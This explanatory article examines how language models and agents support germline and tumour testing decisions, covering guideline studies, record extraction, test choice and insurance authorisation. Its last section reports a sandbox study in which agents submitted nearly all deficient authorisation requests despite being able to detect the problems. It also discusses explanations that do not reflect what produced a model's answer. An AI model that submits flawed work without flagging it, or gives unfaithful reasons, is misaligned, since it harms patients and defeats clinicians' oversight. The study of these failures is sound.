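# Oversight of language model decision support in genetic testing and cancer care

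## How genetic testing and cancer work-up proceed, and where language models enter

Some cancers run in families because relatives share a DNA variant that raises their risk. A germline test looks for these inherited variants, usually in blood or saliva, and its result can also matter to the patient's relatives. A tumour test, or somatic test, looks for DNA changes that arose in the cancer itself, and oncologists use it mainly to choose treatment. Between a diagnosis and a treatment plan, clinicians must decide which of these tests the patient needs, get an insurer to pay, interpret the result and combine it with scans and pathology.

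Hospitals, laboratories and oncology practices are trying large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, at nearly every step of that path. Most of these uses count as decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician a patient-specific suggestion to accept, change or reject. The clinician's review is the main safeguard, and it works much better at some steps than at others.

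### Models, retrieval, fine-tuning and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. After further training on instructions and feedback, it can answer questions, summarise a clinic letter or fill in a form from free-text notes. However, its training text ends at some date, so it may not reflect later changes to guidelines. It can also fluently describe a guideline criterion that does not exist.

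Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. The software searches a chosen collection, such as the current guideline or the patient's own record, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. In *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results*, Coen, Del Fiol and colleagues used this method to design a chatbot for people receiving results from a screening programme in South Carolina. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 access to the programme's web pages and its genetic counsellors' scripts. Most earlier chatbots in genetics were rule-based. They followed scripted paths to scripted answers, which made them consistent but prevented users from asking open-ended questions. With retrieval, the model works from the wrong text if the search misses the relevant page or the collection contains an outdated guideline.

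Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a narrower set of examples, such as several thousand pathology reports labeled with the correct cancer stage, until its outputs fit the task. When a guideline changes, a team that fine-tuned a model on the old criteria may have to train it again, whereas a team that relies on retrieval can replace a file.

An agent is a model that can act in other software. It might open a patient's record, complete and submit an insurer's form, read the reply and send a missing document. It may send a mistake to the insurer before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody uses it.

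### From family history to a test order

Ruth, an invented patient, is 48 and has just learned that she has breast cancer. Her father's sister also had it.

A nurse, genetic counsellor or oncologist begins by taking the family history and deciding what to include. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Genetics Risk Assessment and Counseling (PDQ®)* says a full history covers three generations on both sides, with the site of each cancer, the age at diagnosis, and pathology reports for the most important cancers. Patients often cannot supply all this. They tend to report relatives' breast cancers fairly accurately and gynaecological cancers less so, so a patient could be right about her aunt's breast cancer but unaware that the aunt later had ovarian cancer. A language model could interview the patient before her visit, or collect every mention of a relative from old notes. If it leaves out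 the aunt or puts her on the wrong side of the family, every later step starts from a wrong family tree. The patient would probably spot the mistake if somebody showed her the tree, but a clinician who sees only the finished version has little reason to doubt it.

Next, the treating clinician or a genetics specialist decides whether Ruth meets the criteria for a germline test. In the United States, they usually follow guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres that revises them often. NCCN's *Genetic/Familial High-Risk Assessment* (2024), since superseded, recommended testing for anyone who developed breast cancer at 50 or younger. Ruth qualifies by age alone, regardless of her aunt's history.

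If the patient is 58, her aunt's cancer history could decide whether she qualifies for testing. Under the same version of the NCCN guideline, an older patient qualifies if a relative as close as a first cousin had breast cancer by age 50 or ovarian cancer at any age. Without such a relative or some other qualifying feature, NCCN says only that clinicians may consider a test. ASCO's *Germline Testing in Patients with Breast Cancer* (2023), a guideline from the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the Society of Surgical Oncology, recommends that clinicians offer testing of *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, the two best-known breast cancer genes, to every newly diagnosed patient aged 65 or younger. The two guidelines can therefore differ on the same patient, and an evaluator who grades a model against one will mark down answers that follow the other.

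A model could apply such criteria overnight to every record in a clinic, which no counsellor has time to do. If it suggests a test for somebody who does not qualify, the clinician can see the suggestion and decline it, but nobody is alerted if it fails to flag Ruth. She could then miss the chance to consider a drug, or develop a second cancer that closer screening might have caught early.

The clinician also has to choose the test. Tests range from a few genes to panels of more than 50, and ASCO advises fitting the panel to the patient's personal and family history. Ideally a genetics specialist would help, but NCCN accepts that an oncologist or surgeon may order the test alone when treatment depends on the result and full counselling is not feasible. A model that proposes a panel from Ruth's history could help that surgeon. A panel that is too wide turns up more findings that nobody can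 interpret, but one that is too narrow is harder to recognise as an error. The laboratory returns a negative report that is correct for the genes it examined and looks complete, even though the gene that mattered was not tested.

Then the insurer decides whether to pay. BlueChoice's *Genetic Testing for Breast, Ovarian, Pancreatic and Prostate Cancers*, one insurer's coverage policy, follows NCCN's age limit and accepts breast cancer diagnosed before 51, but it also requires genetic counselling first. If Ruth's surgeon ordered the test without counselling, Ruth would meet the medical criterion but not qualify for coverage. ASCO would offer *BRCA* testing to the 58-year-old with no qualifying relative or other feature, but BlueChoice would not cover a panel for her. The State of Oregon's *Diagnostic Guideline D25, Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing* (2026) ties coverage to Version 2.2026 of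 the NCCN guidelines, dated 10 October 2025, so a language model working from another version could give sound medical advice but a wrong answer about payment.

An agent could gather the evidence and file the request. If a mistake leads to a denial, the clinic finds out quickly and can appeal, though the delay may matter if the test result would affect the choice of operation. Mistakes in approved requests are harder to catch. If the form wrongly states that Ruth had counselling and the insurer approves the request, hardly anyone has a reason to reopen the file.

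### From the laboratory to the tumour board

Suppose the laboratory finds an unusual variant in Ruth's *BRCA2* gene. Laboratory scientists then interpret it using the ACMG/AMP criteria, coded evidence rules that sort variants into five classes from benign to pathogenic. The middle class, variant of uncertain significance, is for variants without enough evidence to decide either way. A model could search the literature on Ruth's variant and propose which rules apply.

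If a laboratory wrongly classifies the variant as pathogenic, Ruth may have healthy ovaries removed, while a wrong benign classification would leave her unaware of her risk. HealthDay's *Family History Drives Cancer Risk in BRCA Test Groups* (2026) puts the incidence of ovarian cancer by age 80 at 29.3% in *BRCA2* carriers and 1.5% in the general population. Both NCCN and ASCO say that an uncertain result should not alter the patient's management. Ruth's oncologist will rarely be able to redo the classification and so will take the report largely on trust. The best chance of discovering an error is probably that a second laboratory has classified the same variant differently, since clinicians can compare classifications in public databases such as ClinVar.

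Meanwhile, Ruth's surgeon and oncologist decide on the staging work-up, which establishes how large the cancer is, whether it has reached the lymph nodes and whether it has spread further. A pathologist checks the tumour for hormone receptors and the protein HER2, because these determine which drugs can work. A model could compare her record with a guideline and list whatever is missing. If the list includes an unnecessary scan, it will cost money and cause worry unless the oncologist removes it. If the list omits a result she needs, treatment could start without it, though one of her several specialists may well ask for it.

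If the cancer has spread or comes back, the oncologist may order sequencing of the tumour, and a model could match the reported changes to drugs and clinical trials. The typical mistake is to confuse tumour sequencing with testing for inherited variants. A variant in a tumour report may be inherited or may exist only in the cancer, and NCCN warns that sequencing the tumour alone may miss about 10% of the inherited variants that would change care. If a model summarises a tumour report that found no *BRCA* variant as "*BRCA* negative", it turns a finding about the cancer into a claim about Ruth and her family. She might also lose a treatment option. Attobrah (2026) explains in *Who Should Get Genetic Testing After a Cancer Diagnosis?* that tumours in people with inherited *BRCA* variants often respond to PARP inhibitors. These drugs block one of the ways cells repair their DNA, and cancer cells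 that have already lost the *BRCA* repair route tend to die when this other route is blocked. To notice the mistake, a reader of the summary would have to check the original report to see which sample the laboratory had used.

Ruth's case then goes to a tumour board, a meeting of specialists that agrees on a treatment recommendation. Ruth and her oncologist make the final choice. The board meeting is likely the best-supervised step of the whole path, because surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists can all object if a model proposes an unsuitable drug. The case summary is a greater concern than the proposal. If a model drafts the summary and leaves out the germline result, the board can reason soundly from incomplete facts, and only a member with the full record open would know.

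The last step, following up when a variant is reclassified, has no scheduled appointment. Laboratories reclassify variants as evidence accumulates, and NCCN reports that 80–90% of the uncertain variants they reclassify move towards benign and 10–20% towards pathogenic. The clinician who ordered the test has to pass the change on, a duty that Pal (2026), in *Breast Cancer Screening and Genetic Testing*, a set of slides on the newer NCCN version, lists among the minimum components of testing outside a genetics clinic. By then Ruth may have moved house or changed doctors. A model could compare thousands of old reports with current evidence and flag those that the laboratory or clinic should review, but if it misses hers, the error may go unnoticed for years.

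Genetic test results can also become outdated. HealthDay's *Have Genetic Testing For Cancer Risk Years Ago?* (2026) describes Tricia James, a Californian who tested negative for a *BRCA1* change in 1996. Nearly 30 years later, her doctors found stage 3 ovarian cancer, which led to a new test showing that she carried a *BRCA1* variant after all. No language model was involved.

### Missed cases, and errors that reach relatives

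When the system suggests the wrong action for a patient, a clinician who knows the patient can object before it causes harm. In a missed case, the system does not flag a patient who needed a test or other action, so the clinician has no suggestion to review.

Checking only the patients whom the software flags will catch wrong flags but not missed patients. In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 need a germline test. The software flags 110 people, 90 of them correctly. Staff who check every flag will find the 20 wrong ones, and the clinic can report an override rate (the share of outputs that clinicians change or reject) of 20 in 110, or 18%. The 10 missed patients are among the 890 whom nobody reviewed. Staff would have to read about 89 records to find each one, which is the work the software was meant to save.

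In germline testing, the harm also extends to the patient's relatives. DePolo writes in *Test Results for BRCA1, BRCA2, and Other Gene Mutations* that a carrier's child has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant. If Ruth carries one and has two daughters, the chance that at least one of them has it is 75%. If nobody tests Ruth, her relatives miss the chance for cascade testing, in which relatives take a test for the single variant that a laboratory has already found in the family.

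Pal describes a real family whose *BRCA2* variant nobody had identified, although one member, a man of 73, had had prostate cancer at 65 and breast cancer at 67. Two younger relatives had just been diagnosed, one with stage II breast cancer and the other with stage IV ovarian cancer. A test six years earlier would have given them the chance of preventive surgery or earlier detection.

A false alarm can also harm relatives, though less obviously. When a relative tests negative for a variant that truly explains the family's cancers, the National Cancer Institute says that person's risk is about the same as the general population's, other risk factors aside. If the laboratory has mistaken a harmless variant for the cause, relatives without it receive the same reassurance and may cut back on screening, even though they could still have inherited the real cause, if there is one. An error in a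 tumour test that concerns only the cancer's own DNA affects Ruth but not her relatives.

### What a system shows as its reasons

Clinicians cannot redo every piece of work, so many systems offer an explanation trace, which is whatever the system shows as grounds for its output. There are four kinds of trace, and they can look very similar on a screen. Suppose a model recommends a germline test for Ruth.

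A language model may print a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text generated before or with its answer. For example, it may write that a patient is 48, the age limit is 50, and she therefore qualifies. When this text comes before the answer, it can influence the answer, though other factors may too. A rationale generated afterward, when someone asks why the model recommended the test, has a weaker connection to the answer because it justifies a conclusion that already exists.

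Cited passages are easier to check. The system displays the line of the pathology report that gives the diagnosis and date, and the clinician can open the report to confirm them. This doesn't show whether the model relied on that line or whether another document in the record contradicts it. Finally, the system may show the rule applied, such as the NCCN criterion on breast cancer at 50 or younger, with the version number. If conventional software ran Ruth's age through a coded rule, that rule produced the recommendation, but a rule that a language model only names is another rationale and may not have produced it.

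Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the answer. A model might learn to flag any letter on a genetics clinic's notepaper. If it flags Ruth for that reason but cites her age, the recommendation is correct but the explanation is unfaithful. A tester could show this by changing her age to 70, deleting the mention of the aunt, and finding that the model still flags her.

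Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The sentence about Ruth's age is highly plausible because an oncologist would give the same reason. The explanation "Flagged because of the notepaper" would be faithful but unconvincing.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a system might report that a 58-year-old woman needs no germline test, citing her lack of family history. Her oncologist, running late, signs off on the report without noticing that the third page of the referral letter mentions her aunt's ovarian cancer.

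## Deciding who should be tested and with which test

Ruth qualifies for a germline test by age alone. Many other patients qualify only through a combination of ancestry, tumour type and the ages at which relatives fell ill, and the NCCN guideline adds caveats to these conditions in footnotes. The people who apply the guideline often have no training in genetics. They also have to find the relevant facts, which may be in a scanned letter from another hospital.

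Recent language models seem good at applying criteria to facts somebody has already laid out, but it is much less clear how well they find those facts in a real record.

### Applying the criteria

The genetic counsellors Terhaar, Tully and Niemchak tested chatbots on the NCCN criteria using invented patients. All three work for Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, but did the study independently. They used version 3.2024 of the guideline, so the study dates from 2024 or soon afterwards.

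They first simply asked ChatGPT, which was running GPT-3.5 at the time, whether a patient met the criteria. The model's knowledge stopped at January 2022, so it applied an old version of the guideline. It also kept replying that it was not a doctor or a genetic counsellor, and it gave different answers to the same scenario.

Next, one user gave ChatGPT a series of prompts to build a list of the current criteria, then asked it about 13 family histories. ChatGPT got 10 right. A second user entered the same prompts in a separate account and got 6 right answers, about what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. (The article gives this as 54%, but 6 out of 13 is 46%.) Thirteen cases are too few to say how accurate GPT-3.5 was. The gap between the accounts is more worrying, because it suggests that a tool could do well when a clinic checks it on one account and worse when staff use it on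 another. ChatGPT also kept confusing first-degree relatives, such as parents and sisters, with second-degree relatives, such as aunts and grandparents.

The counsellors then tried Claude (they do not say which version) because it let them upload an extract from the guideline. Claude assessed the first few families correctly and explained why each did or did not qualify. As the families became more complicated, it made mistakes over Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, triple-negative breast cancer (which lacks hormone receptors and HER2) and families in which three close relatives had breast cancer. It also stated that 51 was less than 50. Because many criteria depend on age at diagnosis, the counsellors concluded that they could not use it.

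That mistake was easy to see because Claude wrote it down. If Claude had answered only "qualifies", a reader would have had to work through the criteria to notice it.

Newer models have since replaced both of these, and NCCN has revised its criteria. Cheng, Giri and colleagues (2026) summarise the latest revisions, including those to the testing criteria for nonepithelial ovarian cancer, a group of rarer ovarian tumours. Nobody could repeat the Claude part of the trial exactly without knowing the model version. *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health*, a review from June 2026, recommends that studies like this report the model version, the date of access and the prompts, because even the same version can answer similar prompts differently.

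CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Prostate Cancer Guideline Interpretation Shows Scaling Feasibility* (2026) describes a study from Oncology Hematology Care (OHC), a large community oncology practice, that gives some idea of how a newer model performs when it is given the guideline. Human reviewers read the charts of men with advanced prostate cancer and decided who qualified for a germline test, who qualified for a tumour test and who had already had one. The researchers treated these decisions as the correct answers, or reference standard.

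ChatGPT received each man's age and level of prostate-specific antigen (a blood marker) at diagnosis, the stage of his cancer, and two grades for how abnormal the cancer cells looked. For the 2023 charts, the researchers used ChatGPT 4.0 and wrote out the NCCN logic as explicit rules. For 2024 and 2025, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 the text of the guideline and had it work out each man's risk category and eligibility. The numbers of untested men below are the number eligible minus the number tested.

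| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts reviewed | 259 | 255 | 177 |
| Eligible for a germline test | 194 | 195 | 170 |
| Had a germline test | 54 (28%) | 82 (42%) | 107 (63%) |
| Eligible but had no germline test | 140 | 113 | 63 |
| ChatGPT's agreement with reviewers on germline tests | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Eligible for a tumour test | 91 | 86 | 70 |
| Had a tumour test | 24 (26%) | 37 (43%) | 56 (80%) |
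| Eligible but had no tumour test | 67 | 49 | 14 |
| ChatGPT's agreement with reviewers on tumour tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ChatGPT did not contribute to the rising test rates, because the researchers ran it on past charts. The practice was running a quality improvement campaign over the same years. In CancerNetwork's *AI Tool Shows Prostate Cancer Genetic Testing Feasibility in Community Care* (2026), David Waterhouse, who led the work, calls the project a failure in one respect because it relied on staff pestering doctors, which the practice could not scale up. He expects the rates to slip once the pestering stops. The campaign may also have inadvertently raised the share of patients with test orders outside the NCCN guidelines, which went from 4% in 2023 to 18% in 2025.

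The agreement figures are good evidence that ChatGPT 5.2 can apply a guideline to a tidy set of facts, but weaker evidence that it can tell eligible patients from ineligible ones. In 2025, 170 of the 177 men qualified for a germline test, so a program that marked every man eligible would have matched the reviewers on 96% of charts. The tumour-test result is more informative because only 70 of the 177 qualified. In 2024, ChatGPT put 8% of the men in the wrong risk category but still got everyone's eligibility right, presumably because neighbouring categories often lead to the same answer.

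The criteria were also easier than the ones Claude failed to apply correctly. ChatGPT was not given family history, so it could not identify a man who qualified only because of his relatives. People had also done the slow part, reading the charts, before the model started. OHC plans to connect the tool to its medical records, but so far the tool has only been tested in a study.

Some researchers prefer not to use the model on individual patients. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) proposes using language models to translate guidelines from NICE, which issues them for the health service in England, into rules that ordinary software can run. One example rule offers surveillance for pancreatic cancer to people at high inherited risk who have a variant in any of four genes, including *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, and a first-degree relative with the disease.

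Software that runs a rule like this will not treat 51 as less than 50, and clinicians can read the rule before anyone uses it. But a mistranslated rule gives the same wrong answer for every patient it applies to, and someone still has to supply the facts about each patient.

### Finding the facts in the record

GARDE, short for Genetic Cancer Risk Detector, already works this way, using rules that people adapted from the NCCN guidelines. Researchers at the University of Utah built it to screen primary care patients who have not had cancer. The screening step uses no language model.

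*Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* (Harris, Bather and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules in full. A patient should have a genetic evaluation for breast cancer risk if, for example, a first- or second-degree relative had breast cancer before age 45, or ovarian or pancreatic cancer at any age. A patient also meets the criteria if three relatives on the same side of the family have had breast or prostate cancer. A second set of rules covers colorectal cancer.

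GARDE could have screened Ruth before she became ill. Her father's sister is a second-degree relative, so Ruth would have met the criteria if her record showed that her aunt had breast cancer at 43. If a nurse had entered "aunt, breast cancer" and left the age blank, that rule would not have applied, and nothing on screen would have shown that the missing age had kept Ruth from being referred.

Blanks like this are common. Harris and colleagues examined records their team extracted in December 2020 from the University of Utah's health system and NYU Langone Health in New York. Among patients with a recorded age, 61% at Utah and 70% at NYU had no family history of cancer on file. (The paper gives 73.2% for NYU, which matches its counts only if patients with no recorded age are included.) Some of these patients may have had no relatives with cancer, but GARDE cannot distinguish them from patients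 who were never asked.

Records of a relative's cancer usually lacked the age at diagnosis. Among patients with a family history, only 5% at Utah and 11% at NYU had an entry that included the relative, the type of cancer and the age. GARDE flagged about 30% of patients with such an entry at Utah and 9% of the others. At NYU, it flagged 23% and 9%. This suggests that GARDE misses people because their records are incomplete. It doesn't prove that filling in the ages would triple the number of flags, since clinicians may record more detail when a family's history already looks worrying.

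Family histories may be less complete for some groups of patients than for others. Among NYU patients with some family history on file, GARDE flagged 4.7% of Spanish speakers and 10.6% of English speakers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded characteristics, and Utah had a smaller one. Spanish speakers may have had fewer affected relatives. But a language barrier may also have led clinicians to ask them fewer questions or record less of what they said, in which case the software would miss some patients who should be referred.

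On *Primary Care Line Leaders*, a University of Utah Health page for primary care managers, the developers respond to the worry about incomplete histories by pointing out that GARDE found 29,301 eligible people among 530,308 screened at four institutions. Many of these people might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the count doesn't include eligible people the software missed, and estimating how many there were would require checking a sample of the patients it did not flag.

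After the trial at Utah and NYU, the Medical University of South Carolina and Weill Cornell Medicine began to implement GARDE. According to *An exploratory mixed-methods study using the ELICIT framework*, published in May 2026, GARDE now screens for hereditary prostate and pancreatic cancer risk too, and lets health systems build chatbots that contact patients, explain the test and help them get it.

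Some of the missing facts are in the record, but in free text. *Identifying Patients Who Meet Criteria for Genetic Testing of Hereditary Cancers* (2022) compared two programs on 100 patients with a recorded family history. One used only the structured fields (the boxes and menus that software can read directly) and found 29% of the patients who met the NCCN criteria. The other also read the comments that clinicians had typed beside those fields, and it found 95% with fewer false alarms. The study came before hospitals had widespread access to large language models, so the gain came from reading the comments and not from any particular model.

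The University of Iowa is trying a language model that reads the whole chart to find men with advanced prostate cancer who should have a germline test. Kenneth Nepple, a urologist there, leads the project, which has funding from the American Urological Association and the drug companies Pfizer and Astellas. Nepple says in Urology Times' *AI-based tool aims to improve genetic testing referrals in advanced prostate cancer* (2025) that only about 15% of eligible patients at Iowa were getting the test, roughly the same as the national rate. Most urologists know the criteria, but applying them is hard because the average patient's chart runs to about 700 notes and 180,000 words.

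The team uses Evidently, a commercial tool that summarises the chart, including faxes and records from other hospitals. Clinicians can also ask it questions in ordinary language. Nepple wrote a prompt to check whether the patient has advanced prostate cancer and whether he has already had a germline test. The answer takes 5 to 10 seconds and links to its sources, so a urologist who reads that a man has advanced disease can open the pathology report with one click.

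Those links are much more useful for confirming that a man has had a germline test than for confirming that he has not. If Evidently reports a test, the urologist can open the result. But no page in the chart records the absence of a test, so the urologist would have to search the 700 notes to be sure there wasn't one. The urologist would also have to search them for any family history that the tool overlooked.

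Iowa's clinicians were already using the tool during visits in November 2025, according to the University of Iowa (2025). A second part, which would search the whole health system for eligible men who have never had a test, was still in development. Nepple says the team checked the outputs over several months, found that they performed well, and has begun asking patients whether their summaries are right. Asking patients is sensible, since a patient may be the only person who knows that his brother died of prostate cancer. But neither source includes an error rate or the number of additional men tested, so it is too early to tell whether the project works.

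### Finding out who has already had a test

A list of patients eligible for a genetic test is less useful if it includes many who have already had it. The Hospitalist describes a study at Renown Health in Nevada that used recorded family history to identify 29,913 people at familial risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The researchers found no evidence of genetic testing for 82% of them. Some of these patients may have been tested elsewhere, or had a test that their doctor mentioned only in a note.

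In *Using Open-Source Large Language Models to Identify Access to Germline Genetic Testing*, Li, Stringer and colleagues (2025) tried to extract this information from notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They used Llama models, which Meta lets others download, so the notes never had to leave the VA's computing environment.

The researchers randomly selected 200 veterans with breast cancer, and software extracted the passages around relevant keywords from each patient's notes. Two experts read these passages, with the full notes available for context, and decided whether the patient had had "access" to germline testing. The whole group settled any disagreements. The automated system used the same passages. It recorded "no" for patients with no passages and "yes" for those with a great many, and used Llama only for the rest.

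On 60 of these in-between patients, Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, scored an F1 of 0.912. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right, here 0.898. Recall is the share of the true "yes" patients that the model found, here 0.921. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which gives about 0.91. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high score by doing very well on one and badly on the other.

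Llama 3 70B's F1 score of 0.912 is less impressive than it looks, because F1 depends on how common "yes" is. In this set, 72% of the patients had had access, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.72, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.84. Llama 3 70B clearly beat that, but the smaller Llama 3 8B (0.811) and the older Llama 2 70B (0.644) did not.

The full system, including the automatic answers, was right for 93 of 100 patients. The experts averaged 96% before they settled their disagreements. The published rates imply that the system wrongly answered "no" for 3 of the 59 patients with access and "yes" for 4 of the 41 without it. A hospital using the system to find patients whom nobody has offered a test would miss those 4, and F1 hardly reflects them because it measures how well the system finds the "yes" patients.

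Some of the errors are understandable. One note said that a clinician had requested a genetics consultation, which was later cancelled because the patient did not meet the criteria. Llama described this correctly but then answered "yes". Another note quoted a patient who had taken a genetic test a couple of years earlier and recalled hearing that they would never get cancer, but Llama found no evidence of a test.

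The definition of "access" is a bigger limitation than the errors, because it includes patients whose doctor only recommended a test or referred them to a counsellor. If Ruth's surgeon had written "discussed genetics referral" and nobody had followed it up, she would count as a success. This definition suited the VA, which wanted to measure for Congress how widely it offered testing, and the researchers then ran the system on all 1,201 veterans in their cohort. A clinic looking for patients who were referred but never gave a blood sample would need a different question and a new set of expert answers.

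### Choosing a panel, an exome or a genome

The clinician also has to choose how much DNA the laboratory should read. For children with a suspected rare disease, the choice is often between a gene panel, which covers a set of genes linked to one kind of illness, and sequencing the exome or genome. Exome sequencing reads the part of the DNA that codes for proteins, and genome sequencing reads nearly all of the DNA. A panel works well if the clinician has a good idea of what is wrong. If not, the responsible gene may not be on the panel.

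Researchers at Columbia University and colleagues at other hospitals first approached the choice of genetic test without a large language model. *Phenotype-Driven Molecular Genetic Test Recommendation for Diagnosing Pediatric Rare Disorders* (Chen, Ahimaz and colleagues, 2023) introduced Phen2Test, a machine learning model that uses a child's demographic data and the diagnosis codes on file before anyone ordered a test. It learns which test specialists tended to choose for each pattern of codes.

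The later journal version, *Phenotype driven molecular genetic test recommendation for diagnosing pediatric rare disorders*, reports training on 1,005 patient records and an AUROC of 0.823. This means that, given one child for whom specialists chose a panel and another for whom they chose an exome or genome, the model would correctly tell which was which about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The AUROC fell to 0.77 for patients from another hospital.

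Columbia University's *New Open-Source Tool Could Speed Up Diagnoses for Children with Rare Diseases* identifies that hospital as the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP). It also mentions that Phen2Test ignores the cost and availability of tests, and that general paediatricians may not trust it. Chen and her colleagues think these paediatricians would benefit most from the tool, because they cannot easily get advice from a genetic counsellor.

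RareDAI, from an overlapping team led by Kai Wang at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, looks like an attempt to fix both problems. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 that reads the clinical notes as well as the diagnosis codes, and it works through seven questions before recommending a panel or broader sequencing. The questions include whether the child may have a congenital abnormality or developmental disorder, whether there is a family history of genetic disease, and whether cost or access is a concern, according to the hospital's May 2026 announcement of the paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. The hospital says the tool "essentially shows the work" behind its recommendation.

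The training method raises doubts about that. The instructions in Wang Genomics Lab's *RareDAI*, the project's public code, start with each child's notes, diagnosis codes and recorded test decision. Researchers put 60% of the patients in a training set, 20% in a validation set for tuning the model and 20% in a test set. A Llama 3.1 model without the special training then writes a chain of thought for every patient in the training and validation sets. The researchers fine-tune a model on the notes, these chains of thought and the decisions so that it learns to produce its own reasoning and recommendation.

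So RareDAI learned from Llama's reconstruction of what the clinicians might have been thinking, not from their own reasons. Suppose a geneticist ordered a panel because the family's insurer had just refused an exome, and never mentioned this in the notes. Llama would still have produced a sensible paragraph about the child's symptoms, and RareDAI would have learned to write similar paragraphs. The data file for this step also contains the test that the clinician chose. If the prompt included that choice, Llama was justifying an answer it had been given.

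RareDAI could also have learned to write the paragraphs and to choose the test independently of each other. Training rewards the model for producing the right kind of text followed by the right test, but it doesn't force the choice of test to depend on the text. The model might choose an exome because the notes match the style of a particular clinic where doctors nearly always order exomes, and still write fluently about developmental delay.

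There is some evidence, however, that RareDAI's reasoning contributes to its recommendations. CHOP reports that RareDAI outperformed both the untrained models and models with traditional fine-tuning by "up to 20%" on measures such as accuracy and precision. Learning to reason through the questions may have improved its choice of test. But the model might also have benefited simply from having more text to learn from, because each chain of thought points out which details in a long note matter. A more direct check would be to change one of the seven answers, say from "no family history" to "family history", and see whether the recommendation changes.

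Even if a model's stated reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, a clinician can use it as a checklist. A paediatrician who reads "no family history of genetic disease" and remembers that the child's cousin has the same seizures can correct the mistake before ordering a test. This is an advantage over Phen2Test's bare codes. The checklist helps least in the case that worries Chen, where a general paediatrician doesn't know enough genetics to tell a good reason from one that only sounds plausible.

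The "up to 20%" is the largest gain, not the typical one, and it could mean 20 percentage points or a 20% relative increase. Surprisingly, the best of the laboratory's own models was a small one, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), working from summaries of the notes. It beat a model with 70 billion parameters that the researchers had compressed to save memory. A hospital might therefore manage with modest computers, but the recommendation cannot reflect any detail that the summary leaves out.

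All of these scores measure concordance, which here means agreement with the test that clinicians chose at the time. Wang presents high consistency with human decisions as a strength, and it partly is for a tool meant to give a paediatrician the advice of an absent specialist. But clinicians do not always order the right test. For example, a doctor might order an epilepsy panel for a child with seizures and find nothing, only for an exome to show the cause two years later. A model that recommended the exome at the start would score lower than one that repeated the doctor's choice.

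The question about cost makes this problem worse in one way, because prices fall and insurers change their policies while the model's training data reflect the old prices and policies. Cost is a real reason to order a panel, and it makes sense for RareDAI to include it where Phen2Test could not. But RareDAI could keep recommending panels for children whose insurers would now pay for genome sequencing.

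Both tools are still at the research stage. Anyone can download Phen2Test, but CHOP cannot release the trained RareDAI model because its training data contain protected health information. Another hospital would have to train its own version on its own past orders, and that version would reproduce the hospital's existing ordering habits. To find out whether the advice is good, researchers would need to follow the children and compare how many get a diagnosis, and how soon, with and without the tool.

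## Agents that request insurance approval for sequencing

When a geneticist chooses exome sequencing for a child, the family's insurer often has to agree to pay before the laboratory starts, a step called prior authorisation. The clinic fills in a form on the insurer's website, known as a payer portal, with the child's details, the diagnosis codes, and the identification numbers of the doctor and laboratory. The insurer then decides whether the test is medically necessary.

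Arora and Liu (2026), in *AutoOnboarder*, cite earlier studies that found insurers denied roughly one in five requests for genetic tests and physicians spent about 13 hours a week on prior authorisation paperwork of all kinds. Delays can also harm patients. A review described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) links restricted access to blood thinners with a higher risk of stroke or bleeding, though its examples are not about sequencing.

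### What an agent does in the portal

An agent for this job consists of a language model and a harness, which is software that sends the model a screenshot of each page or a list of its buttons and fields. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a button or typing a date of birth, and the harness performs it and sends back the new page. One approval request can take dozens of these rounds.

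Handler (2026), in *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve*, lists the steps an agent takes to request approval. The agent opens the patient's chart, finds the diagnosis and procedure codes, and downloads the supporting documents. It then enters the details in the portal, attaches the documents, submits the request, and records the confirmation in the chart. Such agents are already on sale, and Asteroid's *Prior Authorization Submission with Attachments and Clinical Q&A* advertises one that also answers the insurer's clinical questions.

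The agent should sometimes leave a request unsent and tell somebody why. For example, the chart may give a sample date earlier than the child's date of birth, or show that another laboratory has already sequenced the child.

### Finding the problem and submitting anyway

In *Hard to Halt*, a preprint from June, Nie, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a sandbox (a closed imitation of the real setting) with a payer portal for exome and genome requests and a record system holding 836 invented patients. Some records were in order, but others had a deficiency that the agent could not repair, so it should have withheld the request.

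Gemini 3 Pro completed 95.45% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 93.67%, but both also submitted nearly all the deficient requests. Arora and Liu, who work in the same laboratory, put the rate of correct withholding by frontier models in this study below 0.5%. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash completed only 56.05% of tasks and withheld 17.33% of the deficient requests. It may have withheld some of these only because it left nearly half its tasks unfinished, without detecting any deficiency.

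The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro without the portal, and it correctly identified 91% of the problems in the deficient records. Out of 200 deficient requests, it would find the problem in about 182 if asked, but would hold back at most one when working through the portal.

The model submitted bad requests even though it could recognise them. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the browser interaction. Arora and Liu suggest that the stream of pages and clicks takes up the model's limited context and competes with its reasoning. But the model was also given a different task in each setting. Outside the portal, it was asked directly about errors, whereas inside it, checking the record was one part of a long job that normally ends with a submitted form. Asking the agent the same direct question inside the portal, just before it submits, would help to separate these explanations.

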